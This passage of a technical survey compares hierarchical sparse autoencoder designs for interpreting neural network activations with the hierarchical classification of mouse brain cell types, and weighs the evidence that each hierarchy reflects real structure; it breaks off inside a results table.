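The extra level adds little computation. A model with about 16,000 top-level latents and 16 sublatents under each has roughly 260,000 sublatents, but it evaluates only 32 experts per input. Compressing the input for these experts and mapping the results back takes 2 × 32 × 4 = 256 multiplications per entry of the activation vector, compared with about 16,000 for the top-level encoder.

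Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, collected on Wikipedia text in many languages. It reconstructed them much better than ordinary dictionaries with as many latents as it had at the top level, and one version matched an ordinary dictionary that needed four times as much computation. Part of this gain probably comes from using more units at once, since each of the 32 active top-level latents can also activate a sublatent. Absorption on the first-letter test was lower than in ordinary dictionaries and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

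The researchers also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. For English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two languages, compared with 9.8 in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The average was also lower for the other five language pairs. A general latent for marriage responded to the Serbian word "svadba" and the Hindi word "shaadi", and had sublatents for divorce and engagement.

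The evidence for the parent–child links consists mostly of examples like this one, and some of the children are not kinds of their parent. Stanford, for example, appears under "Bay Area" because it is located there. The design also fixes the depth at two levels and allows each parent only one active child on any input. The one-child limit suits dog breeds, since a purebred dog has only one breed, but not refinements that can occur together. Muchane and colleagues report that some latents remain hard to interpret.

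### Children that depend on an active parent

The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues allows more than two levels. It divides the dictionary into layers, and each latent has a parent in any earlier layer or hangs directly from an imaginary root. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation that the encoder computes for latent $i$, the final activation is

$$f_i^{*}(x)=\begin{cases}f_i(x) & \text{if the parent is the root,}\\ f_i(x) & \text{if } f^{*}_{\text{parent}}(x)>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

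This rule is a gate. It applies at every level, so an active latent implies that all its ancestors are active too.

The reconstruction loss sums the errors after the first layer, after the first two, and so on, so it is the Matryoshka loss with layers as blocks. Cao and colleagues analysed this loss for one parent and one child. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the similarities of the parent's and child's decoder directions to the child's concept. If the overlap between the two directions is negligible, an ordinary loss is about $1-S_p^2-S_c^2$, so it makes no difference which latent represents the concept. The layered loss is about $2-2S_p^2-S_c^2$ because the parent contributes to both reconstructions, so it favours a parent that points towards the child's concept.

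Taken literally, the second formula favours a parent that comes to represent the child's concept, which Cao and colleagues list as a possible outcome. A parent with several different children can't match all of them, so it should represent what they share. But the same pressure causes hedging, in which a parent's direction tilts towards those of its children. A high reconstruction score can therefore partly reflect a distorted parent.

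Because of gating, a child whose parent is rarely active gets little training and may die, meaning that it stops activating altogether. The training procedure therefore reassigns dead children, at first every 3,000 steps and later at longer intervals. It gives each parent a capacity equal to the total loss on the inputs where that parent was active, then allocates children one at a time, each to the parent with the highest capacity per child, counting the new one. With four children to place and parents with capacities of 60, 25 and 10, the first parent gets three children, the second gets one and the third gets none.

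So a dead latent gets a new parent because there is error to reduce, regardless of the latent's meaning. Any connection in meaning has to develop afterwards, as the child learns from the inputs on which its parent is active. The Allen Institute's researchers worked in the opposite order, starting with existing clusters and grouping them by similarity. Halfway through training, Cao and colleagues moved the remaining dead latents to the root, where they could activate freely.

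The researchers tested dictionaries of about 24,600 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka dictionaries on absorption, feature splitting and automated interpretability tests, did slightly worse on composition, and reconstructed the activations better. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they weren't copies of one another. Tree SAEs also had the largest share of parent–child pairs that satisfied both of the researchers' conditions, and the assigned parents did slightly better than parents inferred by masked cosine similarity. Since the design aims at those two conditions, this mainly shows that the training works as intended. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), who propose a design with several parents per latent in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, tested a Tree SAE on synthetic data. It found only two of eight single-parent links.

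The main drawback is that many latents are dead, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure. One of their experiments seems to conflict with this explanation, because reassignment brought the share of dead latents close to zero in every layer of a four-layer model, compared with 8% in one layer without it. But that experiment applied an auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents to every layer, while the dictionaries in the main comparison used it only in the first, because this gave better reconstructions. The researchers doubt that a better reassignment rule would solve the problem and suggest a softer gate instead. They acknowledge that some assigned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition.

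### Linking separate dictionaries

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) treat feature splitting as useful information about the hierarchy. Their design, named HSAE without the hyphen, trains four dictionaries together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each dictionary reconstructs the activations by itself with about 50 active latents. A latent in one dictionary can have a parent in the next smaller one.

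Two additions to the training tie the dictionaries together. The first is a small penalty for each parent $p$ with a set of children $\mathcal{C}_p$,

$$\left\lVert f_p(x)\,d_p-\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_p}f_c(x)\,d_c\right\rVert_2^2,$$

which is zero when the children's contributions add up to the parent's. The training also swaps some parents at random for the sum of their children when it computes the reconstruction, at a rate of 5%. Every 5,000 steps, each latent takes as its parent the latent with the most similar encoder direction in the next smaller dictionary. The least similar 20% go without a parent.

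In a Tree SAE or an H-SAE, a child adds detail to what its parent has already reconstructed. In this method, the parent and its children are alternative descriptions of the same content. If only one child is active, the penalty is lowest when that child contributes the same vector as the parent. A comma latent should therefore keep both the general punctuation direction and what is specific to commas, as it would in an ordinary large dictionary.

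Luo and colleagues trained the design on the thirteenth layer of Gemma 2 2B. One general latent for time branched into daily and longer timescales, and the daily branch split into latents for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day. On average, a parent was active on 77% of the inputs that activated its child, compared with 66% when the researchers trained the dictionaries separately and linked them afterwards by the same similarity rule. A language model that judged 5,000 pairs also accepted more of the jointly trained links.

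The researchers measured how often a parent's activity disagreed with the prediction that it is active whenever at least one of its children is. The average mismatch was 21.3, down from 36.1 with separate training. Removing the penalty raised it to 29.7, while removing the random swaps raised it by only 0.9. Forcing every latent to have a parent raised it to 24.0, and fixing the tree early in training raised it to 24.2. Apparently, some latents have no good parent available, and the best parent can change as the latents develop.

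Reconstruction was almost as good as with separate dictionaries. The absorption score fell from 0.156 to 0.078 in the largest dictionary but did not improve in the smallest. Joint training takes somewhat longer, and setting the penalty or swap rate too high worsens reconstruction. The number of levels is fixed in advance, so the tree can't be deeper for concepts that need more levels.

### Explaining what is left over

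Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, looks for structure by choosing the active latents one after another. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built a sparse autoencoder around it. At each step, the encoder finds the latent whose direction best matches the residual, the part of the input that it hasn't yet explained, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

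$$r_{t}=r_{t-1}-(d_{j}\cdot r_{t-1})\,d_{j}.$$

Suppose the input is $3p+c$, where $p$ and $c$ are again perpendicular unit vectors. The dictionary contains $p$, $c$ and an overlapping direction $q=0.6p+0.8c$. Their inner products with the input are 3, 1 and 2.6, so an encoder that chose the best two at once would take $p$ and $q$. Matching pursuit takes $p$ first, which leaves a residual of $c$. The inner product with this residual is 0.8 for $q$ and 1 for $c$, so the encoder takes $c$ and reconstructs the input perfectly.

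After each step the residual is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. This suits a hierarchy in which parent and child directions are perpendicular but siblings may overlap, which Costa and colleagues call *conditional orthogonality*. They tested the method on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts, in which 3 of 11 parents had three children each. The ordinary dictionaries showed absorption. The Matryoshka dictionary kept parents and children apart but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true concepts didn't have. Matching pursuit recovered both kinds of relationship as long as the siblings' true overlap was low or moderate. The synthetic data had the pattern that matching pursuit relies on, so the result is little evidence of how common that pattern is in real networks.

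On four image models, including CLIP, matching pursuit explained more of the variance than the other designs for the same number of active latents. The analyst can also change that number after training. Each step lowers the squared error by $(d_j\cdot r_{t-1})^2$, so adding latents never makes the reconstruction worse, whereas it can in a dictionary trained to use a fixed number. When matching pursuit was trained on CLIP's representations of both images and captions, more of its latents responded to both than in ordinary dictionaries.

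However, the method doesn't assign parents to latents, and the order in which it selects them can change from one input to the next. Selecting latents in sequence also doesn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary also contains the combined direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, the input $p+c$ matches it better than either $p$ or $c$ alone, and the encoder finishes in one step. This may be why Cao and colleagues found more absorption and splitting with matching pursuit than with an ordinary dictionary, even though reconstruction was better. Matching pursuit also takes more computation, because the encoder compares the residual with the whole dictionary at every step. Costa and colleagues present the design as a way to study hierarchical features and don't claim it is better in general.

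### Nesting by construction

The gate in a Tree SAE or an H-SAE ensures that every input that activates a child latent also activates its parent. Similarly, the Allen rule that a subclass lies wholly in one class ensures that every cell in a subclass is also in its class. Coverage is 100% in all three cases, and would be even if the parents were chosen at random, so it is not evidence that the parents are right.

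The two rules have different effects when the data don't nest. If half the cells of a subclass resemble one class and half another, the taxonomists have to choose one, and the labels don't record the conflict. In a gated autoencoder, a child latent can't be active when its parent is inactive, which causes a reconstruction error where the child is needed. Training can reduce that error by making the parent slightly active, because any activation above zero opens the gate. This could explain why the time latent is weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", although Cao and colleagues don't offer that explanation. It would also mean that a Tree SAE can reconstruct activations well even if some of its parent-child links are wrong.

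Every cell in an Allen taxonomy class also belongs to one of its subclasses, so the class is the sum of its subclasses. By contrast, a parent in a Tree SAE can be active when none of its children are. The H-SAE is closer to the cell taxonomy in this respect, because each active parent selects exactly one sublatent, even if that sublatent's activation is close to zero. The penalty used by Luo and colleagues comes closest, since it pushes a parent to equal the sum of its children.

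Without a gate, low coverage can at least indicate a poor fit. Luo and colleagues' training favours agreement between parents and children but doesn't guarantee it, and the level of agreement varies widely between models. In the eighteenth layer of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, parents were active on only 35% of their children's inputs, compared with 31% for dictionaries linked after training. A gate would have raised the 35% to 100% without changing Qwen's activations.

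## Evidence that the levels of cell types are real

The levels of the Allen taxonomy nest because its rules require it, so their nesting is not evidence that they exist in the brain. Most of the other evidence supports the subclasses well and the clusters less well. Very little of it concerns the supertypes specifically.

### Putting held-out cells back

When Yao and colleagues cross-validated their labels on held-out cells with all 8,460 marker genes, the median accuracy was 87% for clusters and 98% for subclasses. With only the 500 genes on the Allen Institute's MERFISH panel, overall accuracy was 76.6% for clusters and 97.2% for subclasses.

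The test is circular, because the held-out cells had already helped to define the clusters. It shows that the labels are consistent, which they could be even if the cells formed no real groups. Suppose cells vary evenly along a line with no gaps, and an analyst cuts the line into 100 equal segments. Measurement noise puts 13% of the cells in the segment next to their own, so the accuracy is 87%. The analyst then combines the segments into ten groups of ten. Only 9 of the 99 borders between segments are also borders between groups, so about one error in eleven now counts, and the accuracy rises to almost 99%. Both figures are close to those for the atlas, even though the cells on the line form no real groups.

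Some of the advantage of subclasses over clusters is automatic, because a cell assigned to the right cluster is always in the right subclass too, and even a cell assigned to the wrong cluster may be in the right subclass.

The drop from 8,460 genes to 500 is more informative. It lowers performance by roughly ten percentage points for clusters but only about one for subclasses. This suggests that differences between subclasses show up in many genes, while some differences between clusters depend on a few. The panel's design exaggerates this contrast, though, because the researchers chose its genes mainly to identify subclasses and treated finer types as a bonus.

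### Testing clusters against data without groups

A stricter test is whether two clusters differ more than two parts of a single population would. An ordinary significance test can't establish this if the analyst used the same data to define the clusters. *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* calls this reuse "double-dipping" and warns that it leads to false discoveries.

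A simple case shows how large the effect is. Take 200 cells from one population, in which the expression of a gene follows a bell curve, and cut the population at the average. The two halves then differ by

$$2\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 1.6$$

standard deviations. A *t*-test that ignores how the halves came about gives a *t* of about 19 and a *p*-value below $10^{-40}$.

The Allen Institute's software also looks for marker genes in the same data that produced the clusters. Requiring at least eight on–off genes between a pair of clusters gives some protection, because random noise is unlikely to produce that many. But if eight genes fade out together along a gradient, two clusters made by dividing that gradient at an arbitrary point could still pass the test.

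Two newer methods build a control into the clustering itself. Grabski, Street and Irizarry published the first, sc-SHC, in 2023. It starts with all the cells in one group and works downwards, accepting a split only if it is stronger than one would expect in simulated data with a single population.

Sant, Mucke and Corces (2024), in *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*, shuffle labels instead of simulating cells. Their program first splits the cells into a tree of clusters that is too fine, then works up from the bottom. It trains a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) to tell each pair of neighbouring clusters apart, and trains others on the same cells with the cluster labels shuffled. If the real labels are no easier to learn than the shuffled ones, the program merges the clusters.

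Sant and colleagues compared CHOIR with 14 other methods on 100 simulated datasets. In 25 of these, all the cells came from one population, and only CHOIR, sc-SHC and one other method consistently kept them in one cluster. Five of the methods can't return just one cluster. However, sc-SHC was conservative enough to merge some distinct populations in the more complex simulations. On a real mixture of 190 cancer cell lines, CHOIR was the only one of six methods that separated every line.

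The researchers also clustered about 160,000 human blood cells by RNA, then checked the clusters against measurements of the cells' surface proteins, which the programs hadn't used. Every CHOIR cluster differed from its neighbours in several proteins. sc-SHC found fewer clusters, and some of them had no detectable protein differences between them.

These benchmarks don't include the Allen taxonomy, so they don't show how many of its 5,322 clusters CHOIR would keep. Running CHOIR on four million cells would also take a long time, since it can be orders of magnitude slower than standard clustering.

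Shuffled labels are a weaker control than a simulated population when cells vary smoothly. A classifier can easily distinguish the two ends of a gradient but can't learn shuffled labels, so a cut through the gradient may pass the test. CHOIR's success with single simulated populations shows that it resists random noise, but not that it avoids splitting gradients. Sant and colleagues themselves describe clusters as proxies for a "highly continuous landscape of real biological features".

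A cluster can also pass without being a cell type. In two of the cancer cell lines, CHOIR split the cells into two clusters, dividing and non-dividing. Both splits reappeared in larger, independent datasets, so they are real. But the same cell can be in either state at different times, so a taxonomy of types would normally group the two together.

Neither method tests the upper levels of the hierarchy. If four cell types differ in two crossed attributes, such as excitatory versus inhibitory and front versus back, all four clusters should pass. The program would still have arranged them in a tree, and the test would not show that a different tree was just as good.

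### Repeating the clustering with other genes and datasets

A more thorough test of stability comes from one region, the mouse primary motor cortex, which helps control movement. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex*, reduced the circularity of cross-validation by dividing the genes as well as the cells. They clustered all the cells with one set of genes. They then used some of the cells to learn each cluster's average expression of the other genes, and measured how well those averages predicted the remaining cells. The error is

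$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{NG}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(x_{ig}-\bar{x}_{c(i),g}\right)^2,$$

where $x_{ig}$ is the expression of gene $g$ in test cell $i$, $c(i)$ is the cell's cluster, and $\bar{x}_{c(i),g}$ is the average for that cluster in the training cells. A cluster that comes only from random noise in the first set of genes should predict nothing about the second.

The averages blur real differences when there are too few clusters, and they become unreliable when there are too many, because each average comes from so few cells. The error therefore falls and then rises as the number of clusters grows, and its lowest point is an estimate of how many clusters the data support.

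That estimate depends on the number of cells. Suppose a cluster with $n$ training cells consists of two equal halves, whose average expression of a gene differs by $\delta$, and the cells in each half vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Treating the halves as one cluster adds about $\delta^2/4$ to the error. Splitting them removes this but adds about $\sigma^2/n$, because each average now comes from half as many cells. The split therefore pays if

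$$\delta>\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 cells, the difference has to exceed $0.2\sigma$, but with 10,000 it has to exceed only $0.02\sigma$. A larger sample can therefore justify splitting the same cells more finely. The test shows that a difference is repeatable, but not that a gap separates the groups.

The results are consistent with this. With enough cells, all but one of the datasets supported about 100 types or more, and the largest supported up to about 600. The error curve had a broad, shallow bottom instead of a clear minimum. Yao, Liu and colleagues think the 600 clusters capture real structure, but that some of it is probably continuous variation within types.

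Comparing datasets reduced the number of clusters the evidence supported. When the researchers clustered eight datasets jointly using half of the genes and tested the clusters on the other half, the most detailed RNA data supported no more than about 100 clusters. They also compared clusters from separate analyses of each dataset. The score was the probability that a cell from the matching cluster looks more similar than a cell from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median score was above 0.8 for schemes with fewer than 50 clusters and about 0.7 for those with 50 to 120.

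Yao, Liu and colleagues conclude that the data support anything from about 30 to 116 types. The lower end is about as coarse as their subclasses, and the upper end is their full list of clusters. Stability therefore rules out some levels of granularity but does not determine a single one.

Most clusters in the whole-brain atlas are unlikely to be artifacts of individual mice. The median cluster has cells from 14 mice, and only 23 clusters have cells from fewer than four. Time of day doesn't seem to explain the clusters either, since none consists only of cells collected during the animals' dark phase. But all these cells went through the same procedure, so these checks can't detect a bias in it.

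### Location, DNA and cell shape

Other kinds of evidence usually distinguish fewer cell types than RNA does. The table shows this for the motor cortex, with figures from Yao, Liu and colleagues and from *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* (Callaway, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which brings together eleven studies of the region.

| Evidence | Types found |
|---|---|
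| RNA from seven mouse datasets | 116 |
| MERFISH map of mouse tissue, clustered separately | 95 |
| Mouse RNA, DNA methylation and open DNA combined | 56 (neurons only) |
| RNA types shared by mouse, marmoset and human | 45 |
| DNA methylation in mice, alone | 42 |
| Open DNA in mice, alone | 33 |

The lower counts don't prove that the other RNA types are false. For example, the methylation data came from fewer than 10,000 nuclei, compared with more than 500,000 cells and nuclei for RNA. But a type that only RNA can distinguish has less support than one that appears in several kinds of data.

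In the whole-brain atlas, Yao and colleagues found that each neuronal subclass is concentrated in a particular region. A cell's coordinates predicted its class and subclass well, and most errors confused closely related subclasses. Predictions were less accurate for inhibitory neurons, many of which belong to types found in several areas of the cortex.

The evidence is weaker for clusters, the finest level. Yao and colleagues report a distinctive location for every subclass and every supertype, but only for "many" clusters, and they don't illustrate the result for supertypes. The labels on the map are also less reliable for clusters, because they depend on the 500-gene panel. And the taxonomy matches the map partly because the researchers had used the map to revise the taxonomy.

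The motor cortex map is a cleaner comparison because the researchers clustered its cells from the map's own measurements. Its subclasses matched those in the sequencing data essentially one-to-one, and its clusters matched well, though less closely. The comparison still isn't fully independent, because the researchers used sequencing data to help choose the 258 genes they measured.

DNA methylation adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to DNA. These tags help control which genes a cell uses, and in neurons they can last for the life of the cell. In *Single-cell DNA methylome and 3D multi-omic atlas of the adult mouse brain* (2023), Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured the tags in about 478,000 nuclei from 117 pieces of brain. They matched their methylation groups to 4,669 (90%) of the 5,200 RNA clusters in an earlier version of the Allen taxonomy. The unmatched clusters were mostly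 rare and contained 2.6% of the cells.

This is weaker support for the clusters than it sounds, because the close agreement in number depends on adding location to the methylation data. Methylation alone produced only 2,573 groups, and the researchers reached 4,673 by dividing these according to the piece of tissue each nucleus came from. They also took the names of the classes and subclasses from the RNA taxonomy, and later rounds of matching worked within the subclasses, leaving little chance to discover a methylation group that straddled two of them. The 90% figure shows that the two kinds of data can be aligned in detail, but it doesn't come from a blind test.

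An earlier study, *DNA methylation atlas of the mouse brain at single-cell resolution* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), used methylation to cluster about 104,000 nuclei from the cortex and other parts of the front of the brain. The first round separated excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells, the second found 41 major types, and the third found 161 subtypes. Many of the major types corresponded to familiar groups, such as excitatory neurons in particular layers of the cortex. The repeated splitting guaranteed that the levels would nest, but the divisions didn't depend on RNA, so this is better evidence for the broad groups than matching cells to existing labels would be.

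Methylation and RNA measurements should still agree to some extent, because a gene with many methyl tags in a neuron tends to be less active there. But their errors differ. Methylation is measured in nuclei, so it avoids the problem of damaged cells leaking RNA.

For neurons of the motor cortex, the most independent evidence comes from Patch-seq, a method that records a neuron's electrical activity and then sequences its RNA. Researchers can also fill the neuron with a tracer to see its shape. Callaway and colleagues report results for more than 1,300 neurons, which they assigned to 77 of the RNA types. Subclass largely determined shape and electrical behaviour. Within a subclass, types with similar RNA tended to have similar properties, but those properties often changed gradually from one type to the next, and few types were uniform.

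Connections fit the taxonomy less neatly. The researchers injected tracers into three regions that receive fibres from the motor cortex and found that each region received input from several clusters, and that each cluster of intratelencephalic neurons sent fibres to more than one region. A biologist could therefore predict roughly how a neuron fires from its subclass, but would learn much less from its cluster about where its signals go.

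Researchers clustered motor cortex cells separately for each species and found 116 types in mice, 94 in marmosets and 127 in humans. When they aligned the species, they found 45 shared types. Some matched one-to-one, while others matched only as groups of similar types. Callaway and colleagues suggest that the matches may be imperfect because the clustering was too fine or too coarse, because very similar types are hard to align, or because some species have evolved extra types. Of these, only overly fine clustering would count against the unmatched types being real.

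The same subclasses appeared in all three species, even though many of their marker genes were not shared. Each excitatory subclass had between 50 and 450 markers, but only 5 to 65 of them were common to all three species. This suggests that a subclass is more than a label for one particular set of genes. Cells in the same subclass may still function differently across species. The giant Betz cells of the human motor cortex belong to the same subclass as certain mouse neurons that send fibres out of the front of the brain, but the human and macaque cells are much larger, and under prolonged stimulation they pause and then fire much faster.

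### The argument from development and evolution

Cell types arise by successive branching, which is one reason to expect a hierarchy. As an embryo grows, a population of similar cells gives rise to several more specialised populations, each of which can split again. If adult gene expression preserves this history, a tree is the natural way to classify the cells. Yao and colleagues describe transcription factors as carrying out a master plan step by step, and Callaway and colleagues say that the hierarchy in the motor cortex reflects developmental origins.

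Some of the best evidence comes from inhibitory neurons of the cortex. These neurons originate in the ganglionic eminences, temporary swellings in the embryonic brain, and the main groups defined by gene expression largely correspond to different swellings. The *Lamp5*, *Sncg* and *Vip* subclasses, named after marker genes, come from the caudal eminence, while the *Sst* and *Pvalb* subclasses come from the medial one. The 2021 methylation study also separated inhibitory neurons by which of these two eminences they came from.

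But a tree of descent groups cells by ancestry, and it matches a tree of types only if related cells stay similar and unrelated cells stay different. If two lineages produce the same type, that type belongs on two branches. This can happen in the mouse brain, where Bandler and colleagues traced astrocytes that had similar gene expression even though their lineages mostly differed.

The Allen atlas contains hints of the same problem. In the cerebellum, astrocytes and inhibitory neurons both express the transcription factor gene *Pax3*. Yao and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that astrocytes and neurons in a region come from common progenitors. If so, a family tree would join cerebellar astrocytes to cerebellar neurons before joining them to astrocytes elsewhere. The taxonomy instead puts astrocytes from all over the brain in one class.

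Some supertypes are stages of maturation rather than separate branches. The four supertypes of oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres, are committed precursors, newly formed cells, myelin-forming cells and mature cells. A cell passes through these stages in order, but the taxonomy lists them as siblings. The distinctions between them may be real without supporting the argument that branching produced them.

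Yao and colleagues count the match between cells' gene expression and their location as evidence for the taxonomy. Two subclasses in the back of the thalamus don't match, because their gene expression places them in midbrain classes. The researchers suggest that these cells may have migrated from the midbrain, which is plausible. But if a match supports the hierarchy and migration can explain any mismatch, location can't count as evidence against the hierarchy. Tracing these cells from the embryo would test whether they migrated.

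Yao and colleagues found 52 sets of transcription factor genes that are active together in particular groups of cells, at every level of the hierarchy. This shows which genes mark a group, but not which ones create it. A similar test could delete a factor in the embryo and see what the affected cells become. If a subclass reflects a developmental choice that the factor controls, cells without it should keep the general features of their class but resemble another subclass. A mixture of features from several branches would suggest that the hierarchy is a poor guide to how cells acquire their identities.

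Such experiments could be hard to interpret because the same factors work in several parts of the taxonomy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that methylation of *Satb1* distinguishes excitatory neurons in layer 4 from those in layers 2 and 3, and also distinguishes inhibitory neurons that come from the medial eminence from those that come from the caudal eminence. Deleting *Satb1* might therefore affect a fine division among excitatory neurons and a broad one among inhibitory neurons.

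Methylation may preserve some developmental history that RNA has lost. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that the gene *Lhx9* was heavily methylated in only one group of deep-layer neurons in the motor cortex, although no cell type in that region expressed it. *Lhx9* helps to pattern the early forebrain, so they suggest that the methylation may be left over from embryonic development. A tree that used such marks could reflect lineage more closely than one built from adult RNA, and the two trees may differ.

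The atlas team, whose senior author is Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, defends hierarchy on evolutionary grounds. The comparison with Linnaeus's ranks is based on the idea that cell types, like species, keep traces of their relationships in their genomes and gene expression.

If cell types carry an evolutionary history, broad groups should tend to be older and more widely shared across species than fine ones. The comparison of humans, marmosets and mice fits that prediction, but it would also fit if the subclasses were sound and the clusters within them were unreliable. The shared types provide stronger evidence, because they generally had 25–50% fewer differences in gene expression between humans and marmosets than between either primate and mice. Random clustering errors wouldn't be expected to follow the relationships between species. This supports the evolutionary account, but it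 doesn't show that four levels are the right way to divide that history.

### Where the hierarchy is weaker

The evidence for intermediate levels also varies by brain region. Yao and colleagues counted the genes that differ between every pair of neuronal clusters within each major region. In the pallium (which includes the cortex), thalamus and cerebellum, some pairs differed by far more genes than others. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had more clusters, and those clusters were more alike. The researchers call the types in these regions "less hierarchical".

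Uneven sampling doesn't seem to explain the number of clusters, which did not follow the number of cells sequenced in each region, even after the researchers corrected for the region's volume. Damaged cells may explain part of the similarity in the hindbrain. The looser clustering rule used in the hindbrain affected too few clusters to explain the whole contrast.

A region with similar clusters can still fit a tree. If every cluster is equally far from every other, the distances satisfy the ultrametric inequality exactly, but the tree is a star, in which all the clusters join at one point with no intermediate branches. Any subclasses or supertypes would then be arbitrary. The real regions aren't this extreme, but the closer they come to it, the less the intermediate levels mean. A wide range of distances doesn't prove that types branch either, since evenly spaced points on a line also have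 a wide range of distances.

Clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain tend to be small and confined to narrow areas, whereas clusters in the pallium spread more widely and mix with one another. Location therefore gives the best support for the finest level in the regions where gene expression gives the least support for the levels above it. Yao and colleagues suggest an evolutionary reason. The lower parts of the brain, which handle functions such as feeding and reproduction, may have changed little, while types in the upper parts, which handle learning and perception, may have diversified more quickly.

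Yao and colleagues tried to capture every dimension of variation at the level of their 5,322 clusters, and they caution that "not every cluster may represent a true cell type". If a disease affects one cluster but not its neighbour, researchers should therefore check whether the two also differ in location, shape or electrical behaviour before concluding that the disease targets a particular cell type.

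## Evidence that hierarchies of latents are real

A Matryoshka dictionary puts some latents early and others late even when the features in the data are unrelated, so the order alone is not evidence of a hierarchy.

### An order without a hierarchy

Suppose a network's activations are sums of independent features with perpendicular directions. One of these features occurs in a share $r$ of inputs and adds a vector of length $a$ whenever it does. A prefix with no latent for this feature can still allow for it on average, because the decoder's constant term can add $ra$ along the feature's direction to every reconstruction. The reconstruction is then short by $(1-r)a$ when the feature is present and over by $ra$ when it is absent, so leaving the feature out costs

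$$r(1-r)^2a^2+(1-r)r^2a^2=r(1-r)a^2.$$

The increases in loss from omitting features add up, so the best prefix of $m$ latents covers the $m$ features whose omission would increase the loss most. A feature that first gets a latent in the fourth prefix adds to the loss three times, once for each prefix that omits it. The Matryoshka loss is therefore lowest when the features whose omission would increase it most come first.

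Leaving out a feature of length 1 that occurs in half the inputs adds 0.25 to the reconstruction error. Leaving out one of length 10 that occurs in only 1% of them adds 0.99, so that feature comes first. Among features of equal length that occur in fewer than half the inputs, the more frequent ones come first. A researcher looking through such a dictionary could mistake this ordering for categories followed by their subtypes.

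Real latents differ greatly in cost. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained ordinary TopK dictionaries of three sizes on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B and ranked the latents by mean squared activation. In the example above, the mean squared activation is $ra^2$, which is almost the same as the cost when $r$ is small. The values fell with rank roughly as a power law, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27. At an exponent of −1.1, the value for the latent ranked 1,000th is about a thirteenth of the value for the one ranked 100th. The fit was only moderate, and the values for the lowest-ranked latents fell faster than a power law predicts.

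Peter and Søgaard describe this as a hierarchical organisation of importance, but it ranks the latents without linking them to each other. They sorted the latents of an ordinary dictionary this way and got usable prefixes without nested training. Matryoshka prefixes still reconstructed the activations better, so nested training does more than sort latents, but the sorted ordinary latents were easier to interpret.

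A direct control is to train a dictionary on data that have no hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with no correlations between them. Shi and colleagues report the results in their survey. When all the features occurred equally often, a TopK dictionary matched 99.9% of the directions and a Matryoshka dictionary matched only one (0.03%). Nesting cannot be the main cause of that low score, because an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary matched only three. When some features occurred much more often than others, BatchTopK matched 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. These scores measure matches to single directions and don't test links between parents and children.

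Finer latents can also appear without finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others in which the data were two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. So when a larger dictionary splits a latent, the split may not correspond to anything in the network.

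### Seven requirements

Grandien and colleagues specified the properties a hierarchy of latents should have, then measured how well existing designs meet them. They worked with images, so latents can be compared by how similar their images are.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each latent is interpretable | Similarity among the images that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | How often the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
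| Siblings are similar | Similarity between the average images of siblings |
| An active child implies an active parent | Activation coverage |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | How often this holds when both are active |
| A child usually refines an active parent | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its most active child |

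The measure of specificity wrongly counts a latent that responds to unrelated images as very general. It works well when every group is coherent. On the official hierarchy of ImageNet labels, the child's images were more alike than the parent's in 94% of parent-child links.

The researchers compared six designs: an ordinary TopK dictionary, the two kinds of Matryoshka (nested dictionaries and nested sparsity levels), matching pursuit, the H-SAE, and EWG-SAE, which gives separate groups of latents different sparsity penalties. Each had about 6,144 latents, with 64 active per input. They trained every design on three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns from images without text), and the part of Google's Gemma 4 E2B that processes image patches.

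Only the H-SAE comes with parents. For the others, the researchers measured activation coverage on 500,000 images, giving more weight to images on which the child was strongly active, and drew a link wherever it reached 0.9. They left out latents that were active on fewer than 20 images, and then removed small isolated groups and links that merely repeated a longer path. They also removed any latent whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary. They scored the finished graphs on a separate 500,000 images. (For Gemma they used fewer images, since each one gives 280 patches.)

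Independent features would rarely produce links under this rule. With 64 of 6,144 latents active, an average latent is active on about 1% of images, so by chance it would cover about 1% of another latent's images. To reach 0.9 by chance, it would have to be active on about 90% of all images, and the 5% limit removes such latents. The links therefore reflect real co-occurrence, but not necessarily categories. One parent in the study responded mainly to birds against open sky, and its children included images of the moon and of plants.

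The table gives the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. "Deeper latents" are those below the second level.

| Design | Latents in the graph | Parents | Deeper latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
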